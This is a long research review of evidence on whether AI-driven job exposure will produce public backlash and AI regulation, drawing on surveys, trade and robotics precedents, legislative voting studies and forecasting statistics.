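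Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, tested whether information would change these views in *No Rage Against the Machines*. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), she ran three experiments in which people saw evidence that automation threatened far more jobs than trade or immigration did. Participants remained opposed to trade and immigration and did not become more supportive of retraining programs.

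Wu thinks the hostility to foreigners has economic origins but is misdirected. If so, a persuasive politician might redirect it at AI. Zhang suggests that economic anxiety may not be its main cause, and that people may instead feel threatened by immigrants and foreign workers as groups, which would leave less anger for a campaign against AI to redirect.

Neither study shows how office workers would respond to generative AI. In Wu's data, people with more education were less opposed to trade and immigration. The workers most exposed to AI tend to be well educated, so they may be less inclined to blame foreigners. They also hear about AI far more often than factory workers in 2016 heard about robots.

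### What people think AI will do to jobs

By late 2024, most people asked directly about AI expected it to reduce employment. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among the 3,304 who had not read a political message about AI, 66% expected it to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Given three descriptions of how language models work, only 24% chose the correct one.

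People who expect AI to destroy jobs do not necessarily oppose it. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025) showed 6,000 Americans and Canadians scenarios in which either AI or offshoring changed prices and employment. This was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to estimate the influence of each. For example, one scenario might combine AI, lower prices and fewer jobs, while another might combine offshoring with the same changes.

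Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, and Democrats did so most strongly. People in a region that loses jobs to AI may therefore react less angrily than people in one that loses the same number to imports. Respondents also cared at least as much about prices as about jobs, so people may tolerate some job losses if AI makes goods cheaper. But if they associate AI with higher electricity bills, opposition could grow even in places that have lost no jobs.

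A second survey by much the same team found more potential for conflict. Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two co-authors asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and workers. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and identified four groups (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). Some respondents expected AI to help workers and lower prices, while a significant share expected it to replace workers and harm consumers.

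People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, such as restrictions on AI use, over policies that help workers adapt. Beliefs about AI already followed party lines, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division. But the survey shows only an association, so party loyalty may have shaped these beliefs as much as the beliefs shaped people's politics.

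### What threatened workers want

Workers seem to respond more to a specific threat to their own job than to general news about automation. Anelli and co-authors (2025) showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues' summary, the videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In Zhang's study, more general information about automation changed neither views on trade nor support for retraining.

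Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, also gave American workers specific information, the probability of job loss in their own occupation, and this changed the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred. So the threat of job loss may affect views on redistribution after all, perhaps depending on whether people read a probability or watch a machine do their work.

Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found that people generally viewed new workplace technology favorably and gave little support to slowing it. The minority who worried about technology did want governments to slow it down, but the study found little evidence that either worry or measured risk increased demand for compensation. The study predates ChatGPT.

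A preference for slowing AI would matter for regulation, because offering displaced workers money might not satisfy them. Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, reports that Americans preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income as a response to job loss. Time's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (April 2026) describes a similar preference among more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, though this averages fewer than 20 people per country.

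But people may be less attached to their jobs than these answers suggest. *What is Work For* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Most said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, while a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120% of it. Surveys about basic income may get a different answer because respondents imagine a payment well below their salary.

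Jacobs also found that people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was "rigged". The relationship was strongest among workers who valued their jobs for purpose, community or status, and such workers were about equally common in white-collar and blue-collar jobs. Threatened workers may blame the political system instead of AI. But people who are generally pessimistic may expect the worst from both AI and politics, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two explanations.

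Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Using generative AI gave participants a more favorable view of the technology and made them more supportive of progressive social policy. It did not increase their fear for their own jobs, so that fear cannot explain the change in their policy views. They may have been thinking about what AI would do to other people.

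### Students in exposed fields

Inglese predicted that students, who have more reason than established workers to worry about the future job market, would turn to protest parties. He tested this with the British Election Study's online panel, which questioned people repeatedly from 2017 to 2024. He scored 18 fields of study by the AI exposure of the jobs their graduates usually enter, and compared how students' views changed after ChatGPT's release.

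The changes were very small. Using two of his three exposure measures, students in fields one standard deviation more exposed moved toward supporting redistribution by 0.02 to 0.03 points on a five-point scale. Support for Labour rose by one percentage point using one measure. Support for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, did not clearly change using any of the three.

Inglese tested five outcomes with three measures each. Four of the 15 estimates were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. The evidence suggests at most a slight move to the left and does not support the prediction about protest parties.

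### Three predictors of support for regulation

A regional forecast relies on measured exposure, which may differ from how much risk people think they face. Their worry about the country may have little to do with either. The table compares how well each of the three predicts policy views.

| Predictor | Study | Views it predicted | Views it did not clearly predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured exposure | Wu | Opposition to trade and immigration | Support for spending on science and technology |
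| Measured exposure | Gallego and colleagues | | Demand for compensation |
| Perceived personal risk | Gallego and colleagues | Support for slowing technology | Demand for compensation |
| Perceived personal risk | Golin and Rauh | Support for higher taxes and handouts | |
| Beliefs about society | Borwein and colleagues | Preference for delaying job losses | |
| Beliefs about society | Churchill and colleagues | Support for basic income, training, taxes on technology firms or limits on working hours, depending on the belief | |

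The last row comes from *Policy interventions for the future of work* (Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner, 2025), a survey of 1,035 Australians. It examined how people expected technology to affect work in general, because most earlier research had focused on people's own jobs. People supported education and training most, whatever effects they expected. Those who expected technology to replace workers also supported basic income and taxes on technology companies, but not limits on working hours. Support for those limits came from people who expected work to become less intense. People who thought technology would make workers' skills obsolete were especially likely to support taxing technology companies, which is closer to blaming the industry than supporting retraining is.

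Measured exposure is a weaker predictor than perceived risk or beliefs about society. Churchill and colleagues cite German research in which people who thought AI threatened their jobs wanted more retraining, but Antoniades and colleagues cite two other studies in which the perceived risk of replacement explained little of people's attitudes to AI. Beliefs about society have the most consistent relationship with policy views, and they can explain why so many people with safe jobs want regulation.

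This ranking is tentative, because none of these studies compared all three predictors of support for AI regulation in the same sample. Some of the gap between the predictors also reflects how researchers measured them, which puts measured exposure at somewhat of a disadvantage. Worry about society and support for regulation are both opinions, and a general distrust of technology companies could produce them together. An occupation score contains errors, and no such attitude connects it to the respondent's other answers.

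### Why national worry weakens a regional map

If people judge AI by its effect on the country, support for regulation can rise everywhere at once. A comparison of regions would not detect this rise, because it measures only the differences between them. Local job exposure could then predict where support is slightly higher, but not whether a majority supports regulation.

Differences between states in support for regulation could be very small. On the Brookings map, exposure ranges from about 10% in the least exposed states to 17% in the most exposed. Suppose a worker with an exposure score of 100% were 20 percentage points more likely to support regulation than one with a score of zero, and nothing else varied between states. Support in the most and least exposed states would then differ by 0.07 × 20, or 1.4 points. By comparison, in the University of Pennsylvania's May 2026 survey, the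 share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI differed by 12 points between Republicans and all Americans. How a state votes might therefore predict its support for regulation better than its mix of jobs does.

The map would regain some value if people's worry about AI's effect on the country depended partly on local conditions. People may judge that effect by what happened to a neighbor or by layoffs on the local news, and local unemployment claims do predict opinions of the economy. Researchers could test this by surveying people in many commuting zones about AI's effect on the country and checking whether those in more exposed zones were more worried than similar people elsewhere. The studies above sampled individuals across whole countries and did not make this comparison, so they cannot rule out a local effect.

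### From opinions to political action

In most of these experiments, participants only read or watched something about losing their jobs. Antoniades and colleagues warn that such framing can strongly influence the answers. It may exaggerate the effect of AI, because participants are thinking about a threat they would normally ignore, or understate it, because they don't actually lose any income. Participants usually answer within the same session, so the results do not show whether a change of opinion would last until an election.

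Battiston and colleagues, unlike most researchers, asked people to act. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. The pessimistic statement, which promised to protect workers, raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced one raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Politicians can therefore influence how much intervention people want, at least for a few minutes.

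Participants could also support one of three petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement reduced willingness to sign by about three percentage points. More than half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, which favored both promoting AI and protecting workers, and 36% chose the pessimistic one.

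Most people who tell pollsters they want action on AI may therefore do little about it. Signing a petition is also easier than changing one's vote, which means giving up a party one prefers on other issues. But the experiment took place in late 2024, when few politicians were campaigning on AI, and a petition inside a survey lacks the organizers and publicity of a real campaign.

Evidence about candidates also suggests caution in predicting a backlash. According to Battiston and colleagues, Borwein and co-authors found in 2024 that support for candidates who promised to protect workers did not rise in response to automation and AI the way it did in response to offshoring. Antoniades and colleagues cite Andrew Yang, who centered his 2020 presidential campaign on job losses from technology but won little support. However, voters had many other reasons to reject Yang, and ChatGPT did not yet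 exist.

### Opinion during 2026

In Canadian polls, concern about AI is widespread but not urgent. Unpublished's *Poilievre Isn’t Ready for What AI Will Do to the Economy* (2026), an April column, reports Abacus Data polling in which six in ten Canadians expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Nearly half worried that it could force them to change careers within five years. But in a survey earlier that year, only five of 1,500 people said AI was keeping them up at night. The column warns that this could change quickly, as it did with immigration, which had not been a defining issue two years earlier.

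*Artificial intelligence, real concerns* (Angus Reid Institute, 2025) found in November 2025 that the vast majority of Canadians were concerned about AI's effects, including job losses. In June 2026, the institute found that Canadians wanted heavy regulation even if it slowed AI's development (Angus Reid Institute, 2026). In *Canadians Want AI Regulated — And Taxed*, Fric and Fournier (2026) thought the most striking result was broad agreement that companies should pay if they use AI to replace workers. The polls used different questions, so they do not show that Canadians became more hostile to AI between November and June.

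The survey by Bloom and Makridis is better evidence of change in the United States, because it covers several years and found a clear partisan gap in fear of job loss only in early 2026. In the experiment by Magistro and colleagues, Democrats had been especially likely to prefer AI to offshoring. People can prefer AI to offshoring and still fear losing their jobs to AI, so that preference may not prevent a backlash against AI in Democratic places.

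## From local discontent to lawmakers and regulation

For a backlash to become regulation, it has to change legislators' votes on AI, and change enough of them to pass a bill. Trade with China provides evidence for the first step. House members from districts hit by imports became somewhat more likely to oppose trade bills, but Congress still made the low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. There seems to be no comparable test for AI, and most AI bills deal with problems that have little to do with where exposed jobs are.

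### Votes on trade with China

The main precedent is Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, which related the import shock measured by Autor, Dorn and Hanson to roll-call votes by individual House members from 1990 to 2010. The study used classifications from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, to decide which trade bills promoted trade. Representatives of harder-hit districts voted in a more protectionist direction on trade bills, but their votes on other bills did not change.

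If imports had changed members' general outlook, their votes on taxes or welfare should have moved too. Members seem instead to have adjusted the one position that was most relevant to local losses. The effect was strongest where incumbents were most at risk of losing. Import shocks did not lower incumbents' reelection rates, attract more primary challengers or change which party held the seat. Feigenbaum and Hall conclude that incumbents protected themselves through their trade votes. An analyst who looked only at election results would have missed this response. (The more extreme legislators described earlier mostly arrived with the 2010 election, and its winners took office after these data end.)

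*Did US Politicians Expect the China Shock?* (Bombardini, Li and Trebbi, 2023) estimates how much local exposure to import competition affected the House's repeated votes between 1990 and 2001 on whether to keep low tariffs on Chinese goods. A member whose district was at the 75th percentile of the coming import shock was 3 to 5 percentage points less likely to vote to keep them than one at the 25th percentile. The same percentile difference in ideology changed the probability by 13 to 17 points. Local interests mattered more to Democrats and to members who had won narrowly.

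An effect of this size can decide only close votes. If half of the 435 House members represented hard-hit districts, and each became four percentage points less likely to support a bill, the bill would lose about nine votes.

Most of the imports came after these votes, so members were responding to losses they expected. Bombardini and colleagues estimated that members knew enough to predict at least 55% of the variation in the coming shock. They got some of this information from labor unions and research groups. In the 2000 debate, one member cited a forecast that California would lose 87,294 jobs. Digital Planet's index now gives legislators similar forecasts for AI, so they could act before any displacement occurs.

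But members' foresight got worse during the 1990s, probably because China's strengths shifted to other industries. Maps of automation risk have also changed quickly, so legislators could easily prepare for losses in the wrong places. Better forecasts might not have changed much. In simulations, giving every member perfect information barely changed support for China, but making members care more about local losses would have defeated the legislation.

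AI exposure depends on occupation rather than industry, and some trade research has studied occupational exposure too. *Agricultural Comparative Advantage and Legislators Support for Trade Agreements* cites Owen (2017), who found that legislators from districts with many offshorable jobs were more likely to oppose trade agreements. Employers can offshore office work as well as factory work, so this finding is a closer parallel to AI than most studies of imports are.

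Legislators may not respond much to voters' opinions. In *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld (2023) tracked members' positions before the 1993 vote on the North American Free Trade Agreement and found no evidence that members followed shifts in their constituents' opinions. If the same is true of AI, polls that show broad support for regulation will be a poor guide to votes in Congress.

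Evidence on the final step, from legislators to policy, is mostly at the national level. Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2021) found in *The backlash of globalization* that voters, legislatures and governments in 23 advanced democracies had moved toward protectionism since the mid-1990s. Trade policy followed, especially after the 2008 financial crisis. Fajgelbaum and co-authors, cited by Bombardini and colleagues, found that the 2018 US tariffs gave the most protection to counties where the two parties were nearly tied. A region may therefore need to be politically competitive as well as economically damaged to get the policy it wants.

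### Robots, campaign visits and a move to the right

The evidence on robots comes from *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter that compared robot exposure in 722 commuting zones with the 2016 presidential candidates' visits, using European robot adoption as the instrument. One more unit of exposure brought 0.84 extra visits from Donald Trump in October, when the average was 0.82, and 0.45 in November, when the average was 0.29. Hillary Clinton's visits showed no clear relationship with robot exposure.

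These figures are uncertain. The October result is significant only at the 10% level, and there is no significant effect for July to November as a whole. Petrova and colleagues also give larger figures in their introduction, 1.03 and 0.7 visits. There they define the unit of exposure as one robot per thousand workers, but elsewhere they define it as one standard deviation. More than half of Trump's visits were to Rust Belt states, several of them closely contested, and the analysis does not adjust for how close the race was in each state.

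Trump's message in such places was not about robots either. At a metal recycling plant in Monessen, Pennsylvania, he blamed politicians for moving jobs and factories overseas through globalization. A campaign can therefore give more attention to people who have lost work to machines without proposing any policy on automation.

The chapter's second analysis uses NOMINATE scores, which place House members on a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right) based on their roll-call votes. Across all zones, robot exposure was unrelated to the scores in 2016. In zones with above-median manufacturing, one more unit of exposure was associated with a score 0.03 further right, or 1.5% of the scale's length, after adjusting for the score in 2012.

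Even a large move to the right in NOMINATE scores would not show a demand to regulate robots, because the scores combine votes on every subject that reaches the House floor. Conservative members generally oppose new taxes and rules for business, so a representative who moved right would, if anything, be more likely to vote against a tax on robots. Feigenbaum and Hall separated trade bills from all others and showed that only the trade votes changed. To find a backlash against AI, researchers would similarly need to separate votes on AI from other votes.

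### Who speaks about AI and work

Politicians talk about AI's effect on work much more than they used to, but still rarely. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then had a language model identify the speeches about work and classify what each one said. In 538 test cases, the model and a human coder agreed 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. Such speeches rose from about 0.2% of the total in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026.

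Few of these speeches resemble a backlash. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were investment or other support for adopting AI, 21.8% were regulation or restriction, 20.6% were training, and 2.3% were compensation for people who lose out. The United States was among the countries where speakers leaned most toward describing AI as an opportunity.

Politicians' ideology predicts how they describe AI's effect on work. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat, while 80% to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right speakers described an opportunity. The radical right's position is surprising because Europeans whose jobs are vulnerable to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. These parties have won such workers' votes without campaigning against the technology. Chueri and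 Törnberg suggest that parties fit AI into language they already use, which for the radical right includes national strength and competitiveness.

Parties in government were also more favorable to AI than opposition parties, after adjusting for ideology, country and year. A party's hostility to AI might therefore fade once it takes office. But the models do not include the jobs in each member's constituency, so they cannot show whether members from exposed constituencies speak differently from others in their party.

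### What local officials expect

Local officials are closer to the affected workers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across the two surveys, 48% expected AI to reduce jobs in their own community between 2025 and 2050, and 17% expected it to increase them.

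Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% in the year between the surveys. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. ChatGPT's release probably contributed, but local job losses can hardly explain such a rapid change across the country.

Officials of both parties expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about policy. Overall, 76% favored retraining, but only 24% thought a universal basic income would be beneficial. Officials who agree that AI will eliminate local jobs may therefore still disagree about what law to pass. More than half also thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

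These surveys are now old. Hatz and colleagues compared officials by party, gender and education, but not by the mix of jobs in their communities. Matching officials' answers to local exposure scores would show whether those in more exposed places expect larger losses.

### The missing study of AI exposure and legislators

No published study appears to relate a legislative district's AI exposure to its representative's bills, votes or speeches. The closest evidence is Digital Planet's finding that the states most at risk legislate four times as much on AI as the safest ones. As explained earlier, that difference could have other causes.

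Counting bills is also a poor way to measure regulation. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that richer states have more failed AI bills and higher failure rates. Well-educated states tend to introduce more ambitious and complex bills, which divide the groups whose support is needed to pass them. Since AI-exposed states tend to be rich and well educated, they could introduce many bills without passing many laws.

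According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, only 175 of the 1,116 state AI bills introduced between 2020 and 2025 became law, or about 16%. The total excludes nearly 400 bills that were listed in a widely used database but had nothing to do with AI.

Job losses might even reduce AI legislation. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the researcher Chinnu Parinandi said that states adopted fewer AI laws when unemployment and inflation were rising. Legislators may be reluctant to burden businesses in bad times. But that unemployment mostly had causes other than AI, and if voters had blamed AI for it, they might have pressed legislators to adopt more AI laws.

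A proper test would compare how legislators from the same party vote on the same bill when their districts differ in AI exposure. It would also adjust for education and city size, for the same reasons that studies of voters should. The main obstacle may be a shortage of suitable bills.

### Which AI laws job exposure should predict

If imports are closing furniture factories, a tariff on furniture targets the cause of the job losses, so a representative's vote on it is easy to interpret. Votes on AI bills are harder to interpret because the bills cover many unrelated problems. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* lists children's mental health, automated decisions and worst-case catastrophes among the common themes. Bloomberg Government reported in *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) that states have done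 little about job losses. The few proposals include training in AI skills and a New York tax on businesses that automate jobs.

The table gives the expected relationship for each type of law. These expectations follow from what the laws do, and nobody has tested them.

| Type of law | Should local job exposure predict support? | Likely better predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes or limits on replacing workers | Yes | Party, unions, employers' opposition |
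| Retraining and income support | Somewhat, where displaced workers would struggle to find jobs | Party, especially for income support |
| Limits on data centers | No | Planned construction, electricity prices |
| Rules for automated decisions, such as in hiring | Slightly | Party, views on discrimination and consumer protection |
| Child safety | No | Parents' concerns, publicity about harm to children |
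| Catastrophic risk | No | Beliefs about the risk, presence of AI developers |

Data centers are the clearest case where local opposition doesn't match labor market exposure to AI. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 49% of Americans opposed building new ones in their area. But developers have been building mainly in rural states, so ballot measures against data centers are weak evidence about displacement.

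For retraining and income support, the relationship could be positive or negative. *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution and the Political Viability of Free Trade* (Lake and Millimet, 2015) examines votes in Congress on 11 trade agreements between 2003 and 2011. It finds that members were modestly more likely to support an agreement when they expected more federal aid for workers who lost their jobs to trade. Legislators from AI-exposed districts might similarly accept automation in return for such aid, so local losses could lead to more spending and fewer restrictions.

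Bills about catastrophic risk could mislead a researcher in a different way. San Francisco has many exposed workers, but it also has several leading AI developers, and its legislators may sponsor safety bills because they know the industry well. A regression could then link exposure to support for AI regulation even if no voters in exposed places fear for their jobs.

Combining all AI bills can also hide a real effect. Suppose a legislature votes on 20 AI bills, two of which concern job losses. If local exposure raises support for those two by five percentage points and has no effect on the others, the average effect across all 20 is half a point.

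### Lobbying, parties and federal power

AI is more likely than import competition to divide employers and workers. A tariff could benefit both groups in a furniture town. But an insurance company that replaces its claims clerks with AI saves money, so it has reason to oppose limits on automation, while the clerks have reason to support them. A legislator from an exposed district may hear from both sides, and the company will often be better organized.

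There is little direct evidence on AI lobbying. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The survey ran in late 2021 and early 2022, and only about 2% of invited legislators responded. The paper found that the parties often cooperated on early AI bills, partly because neither had a settled position. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger rules. Party positions, lobbying and the strength of proposed rules could therefore change votes on AI without any change in local jobs.

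Party is also a strong competing explanation for how lawmakers vote. Che and colleagues compared House members who had barely won their seats, because districts that narrowly elect a Democrat should be much like those that narrowly elect a Republican. Members from these similar districts voted differently on trade depending on their party, and the differences followed the parties' changing positions, described earlier, though the estimates for 2012 to 2016 are imprecise.

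Party leaders and ordinary members can disagree. In the 2000s, House Democratic leaders joined Republicans in supporting new trade agreements that many of their own members opposed. Leaders can also keep a bill from reaching a vote, so discontent in exposed districts may not appear in the voting record.

The division of power between the states and Congress affects whose discontent can influence AI law, because a state legislature can respond to its own exposed workers even if most of the country is unconcerned. Despite the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, legislators in 19 states had introduced or prepared more than 150 AI bills by early 2026, according to LexisNexis' *States continue to focus on AI early in 2026* (2026). Missouri had 26 and New York only six, although New York is one of the most exposed states. These early counts may partly reflect when each legislature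 accepts bills.

If Congress overrides state laws, workers in exposed states will need support from the rest of the country. That support is harder to win in the Senate, because low-exposure states such as Wyoming and North Dakota have as many votes there as California and New York. The Institute for Family Studies, an advocacy group, claims in *Patchwork or consensus?* that technology lobbyists have sought the broadest possible override. Congressional staff seem less enthusiastic, since 57% of aides in a survey described in the group's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) preferred a combination of federal and state rules.

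A bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers, according to the Institute for Family Studies. An override of state AI laws with exceptions only for those groups could block state laws against replacing workers, which are the laws that local job losses are most likely to inspire.

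## From a causal estimate to a forecast

Even if economists knew exactly how much an extra unit of AI exposure changes a region's vote, they could still forecast the next election badly. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli 2010) distinguishes explaining, which means testing whether one thing causes another, from predicting new observations. Few researchers check the common assumption that a model that explains well will also predict well. Shmueli and a co-author searched 1,072 articles in two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical ones that made predictive claims. Only seven of those had made or tested predictions properly.

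A simple model shows what a forecast needs:

Y_i = a + b × X_i + e_i

Y_i is the change in region i's vote, or in some other measure of backlash such as support for limiting AI. X_i is the region's AI exposure, in standard deviations above or below the average region. The effect of one standard deviation is b, which corresponds to β in the shift-share regression. The change in a region of average exposure is a, which represents the national change, and e_i is everything else that affects region i. Studies of trade and robots are designed to estimate b, and their estimates are valid only under one of the exogeneity conditions that Borusyak and colleagues describe. A forecaster also needs a, and some idea of how large e_i can be.

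### A backlash felt everywhere

The table shows three invented countries in which AI changes support for strict limits on the technology. The figures are in percentage points.

| | Low exposure (X = −1) | Average exposure | High exposure (X = +1) | Estimate of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only more exposed regions react | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The whole country turns against AI | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
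| Cheaper goods offset the discontent | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A comparison of regions gives the same estimate in all three countries, although only the second has a backlash large enough to change national policy. Researchers can calculate *a* after an election, but it includes every national influence on the vote, such as the president's popularity and the price of gasoline. The regional comparison cannot separate AI's contribution to *a* from these other influences.

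Economists call this the missing intercept problem. *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates it by letting each region's outcome depend on its own exposure, with effect β, and on the national average, with effect γ. The national effect is then β + γ, but the regional comparison estimates only β. Autor, Dorn and Hanson multiplied their regional estimate by national import growth and concluded that Chinese competition explained a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment. According to the slides, that calculation is valid only under strong assumptions. The same problem arises in Huang's model of AI and employment, where the national effect could be positive even though exposed zones fell behind less exposed ones.

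Chodorow-Reich (2019), in *Regional Data in Macroeconomics*, gives three reasons why regional and national effects differ, and each has a political equivalent:

- The shock may also affect the regions used for comparison. If layoffs in Seattle frighten people in Spokane, Spokane no longer shows how people would have voted without AI.
- Effects too small to detect in any one region can add up. Suppose layoffs in one commuting zone raise opposition to AI by 2 points there, and news coverage raises it by 0.01 points in each of the other 721. If the zones have equal populations, the changes elsewhere total 7.2 points, more than three times the local effect.
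- National institutions respond to national shocks but rarely to local ones. The Federal Reserve doesn't cut interest rates because one town loses jobs, and a party doesn't rewrite its platform for one town either.

When theory establishes the direction of such spillovers, Chodorow-Reich treats the regional estimate as a bound on the national effect. If spillovers could only increase opposition to AI, as news of layoffs might, the regional estimate would be a lower bound. But AI could also lower prices and make people everywhere more tolerant of it, so forecasters cannot assume that the national effect is at least as large as the regional estimate.

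Repeated national polls can record a rise in concern that regional comparisons miss, though finding the cause would take other evidence. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. The share naming technology was 1% in April 2026 and less than half a percent in July.

### A real effect that predicts little

Suppose the forecaster only wants to know which zones will swing furthest toward candidates who would restrict AI. The national change doesn't affect this ranking, because it is the same everywhere. If b is again 0.5 points and the other local causes, e_i, have a standard deviation of 4 points, exposure contributes 0.5², or 0.25, to the variance of the swing, and the other causes contribute 4², or 16. Exposure therefore explains 0.25 / 16.25, or about 1.5%, of the variance between zones.

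A study could still find a highly significant effect. With 722 independent zones, the standard error of b would be about 4/√722, or 0.15, so the estimate would be more than three standard errors from zero. Significance depends on how precisely researchers know the average effect, which they can do even when individual zones vary widely around it.

If one zone is a standard deviation above the mean in exposure and another is exactly average, the expected gap between their swings is 0.5 points. But the gap due to other causes has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. If the effects of those causes are normally distributed, the more exposed zone will swing further only 53% to 54% of the time. Similarly, about 10 of the 72 most exposed zones would be among the 72 with the largest swings, compared with 7 of 72 zones drawn at random.

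Forecasts for groups of zones can be much more accurate than forecasts for single zones, because local causes partly cancel out. In the same example, the 72 most exposed zones would on average swing about one point further than the other 650. If zones were independent, a prediction that the exposed group would swing further would be right about 97% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a fall in house prices or a popular mayor's endorsement could move many big cities together.

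Shmueli's formula for prediction error shows how a real cause can even make a forecast worse:

Expected squared error = variance from other causes + bias² + estimation variance

In the example, the variance from other causes is 16 with or without exposure in the forecast. Leaving exposure out adds an average squared bias of 0.25. Including it removes that bias but adds an average squared error of about 16/n from estimating b with data from n independent zones. This error is 0.02 with 722 zones, so including exposure helps slightly, but it is 0.32 with 50 zones, so the forecaster would do better to ignore exposure. Because zones with similar jobs share many shocks, 722 of them may contain far less information than 722 independent zones would.

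### Borrowing an estimate from trade or robots

Nobody has a reliable estimate of b for generative AI, so a forecaster might use one from studies of Chinese imports or robots. That estimate would be right only if AI exposure caused similar job losses, the affected workers reacted similarly and blamed similar targets, and a party was ready to use their discontent.

Forecasting votes from job losses first requires converting one into the other. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points. Frey and colleagues estimated that it raised the Republican vote by 1.3 points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a little over 3 points of the vote for each point of employment lost. In the payroll example, a region with 20% more exposed young workers than average lost an extra 0.2% of its jobs. If 60% of its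 residents work, that is 0.12 points of employment, which implies a swing of 0.4 points in the vote. But this conversion assumes that robots changed votes only through lost jobs, and it combines two uncertain estimates from different periods.

Job losses may also do less damage to a town when AI causes them than when imports do. David Autor said in remarks posted by MIT that firms experienced Chinese competition as purely harmful, whereas AI can raise their productivity while disrupting their workers. A furniture company that loses sales to imports may close and stop paying local taxes, while an insurer that replaces its clerks with AI may stay, expand and hire other people. EIG's *AI versus the China Shock* describes the AI shock as still only potential, so nobody can yet check whether its local effects last as long as those of imports did.

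Workers exposed to AI also differ from those who lost jobs to trade. Chakravorti argued in the Financial Times that the latter lacked professional networks and media skills, which drew them to ideological extremes and to a populist. If office workers have both, as he believes, an estimate based on trade would predict the wrong kind of reaction. Jacobs found that among British workers who value their jobs for community or status, those more convinced that AI would replace them held more left-wing economic views. The difference was modest, about 0.12 standard deviations among those who value community. By contrast, majority-white areas hit by imports elected conservative Republicans.

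People may assign less blame for job losses from AI than they did for losses from trade, since in experiments they preferred AI to offshoring and considered layoffs from automation harder to prevent. Parties can increase that blame, but few seem ready to. In the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg analyzed, social democrats described AI as a threat to work about as often as an opportunity, but the responses they proposed leaned toward supporting adoption. Greens divided evenly between adoption and regulation, and only the radical left mainly proposed restrictions. Some politicians are trying to lead a backlash. In the United States, Senator Sanders published a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million jobs in a decade, but he is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats and does not set their position.

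Even the direction of the effect may not carry over from robots to AI. Robots seem to have helped Republicans, but Antoniades and colleagues found that AI hiring was associated with Democratic gains.

### Multiplying uncertain links

Forecasters rarely know the probability of any link in the chain from exposure to regulation, and two people who differ moderately about each link can reach opposite conclusions about whether to expect a law. If all five links have a probability of 0.6, the chain holds 8% of the time. If they all have a probability of 0.9, it holds 59% of the time.

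Errors in the size of an effect also compound. Suppose a forecaster multiplies four estimates: jobs lost per unit of exposure, blame per job lost, votes per person who blames AI, and legislators' responses per vote. If each could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16 when all the errors run in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the equivalent margin is a factor of four.

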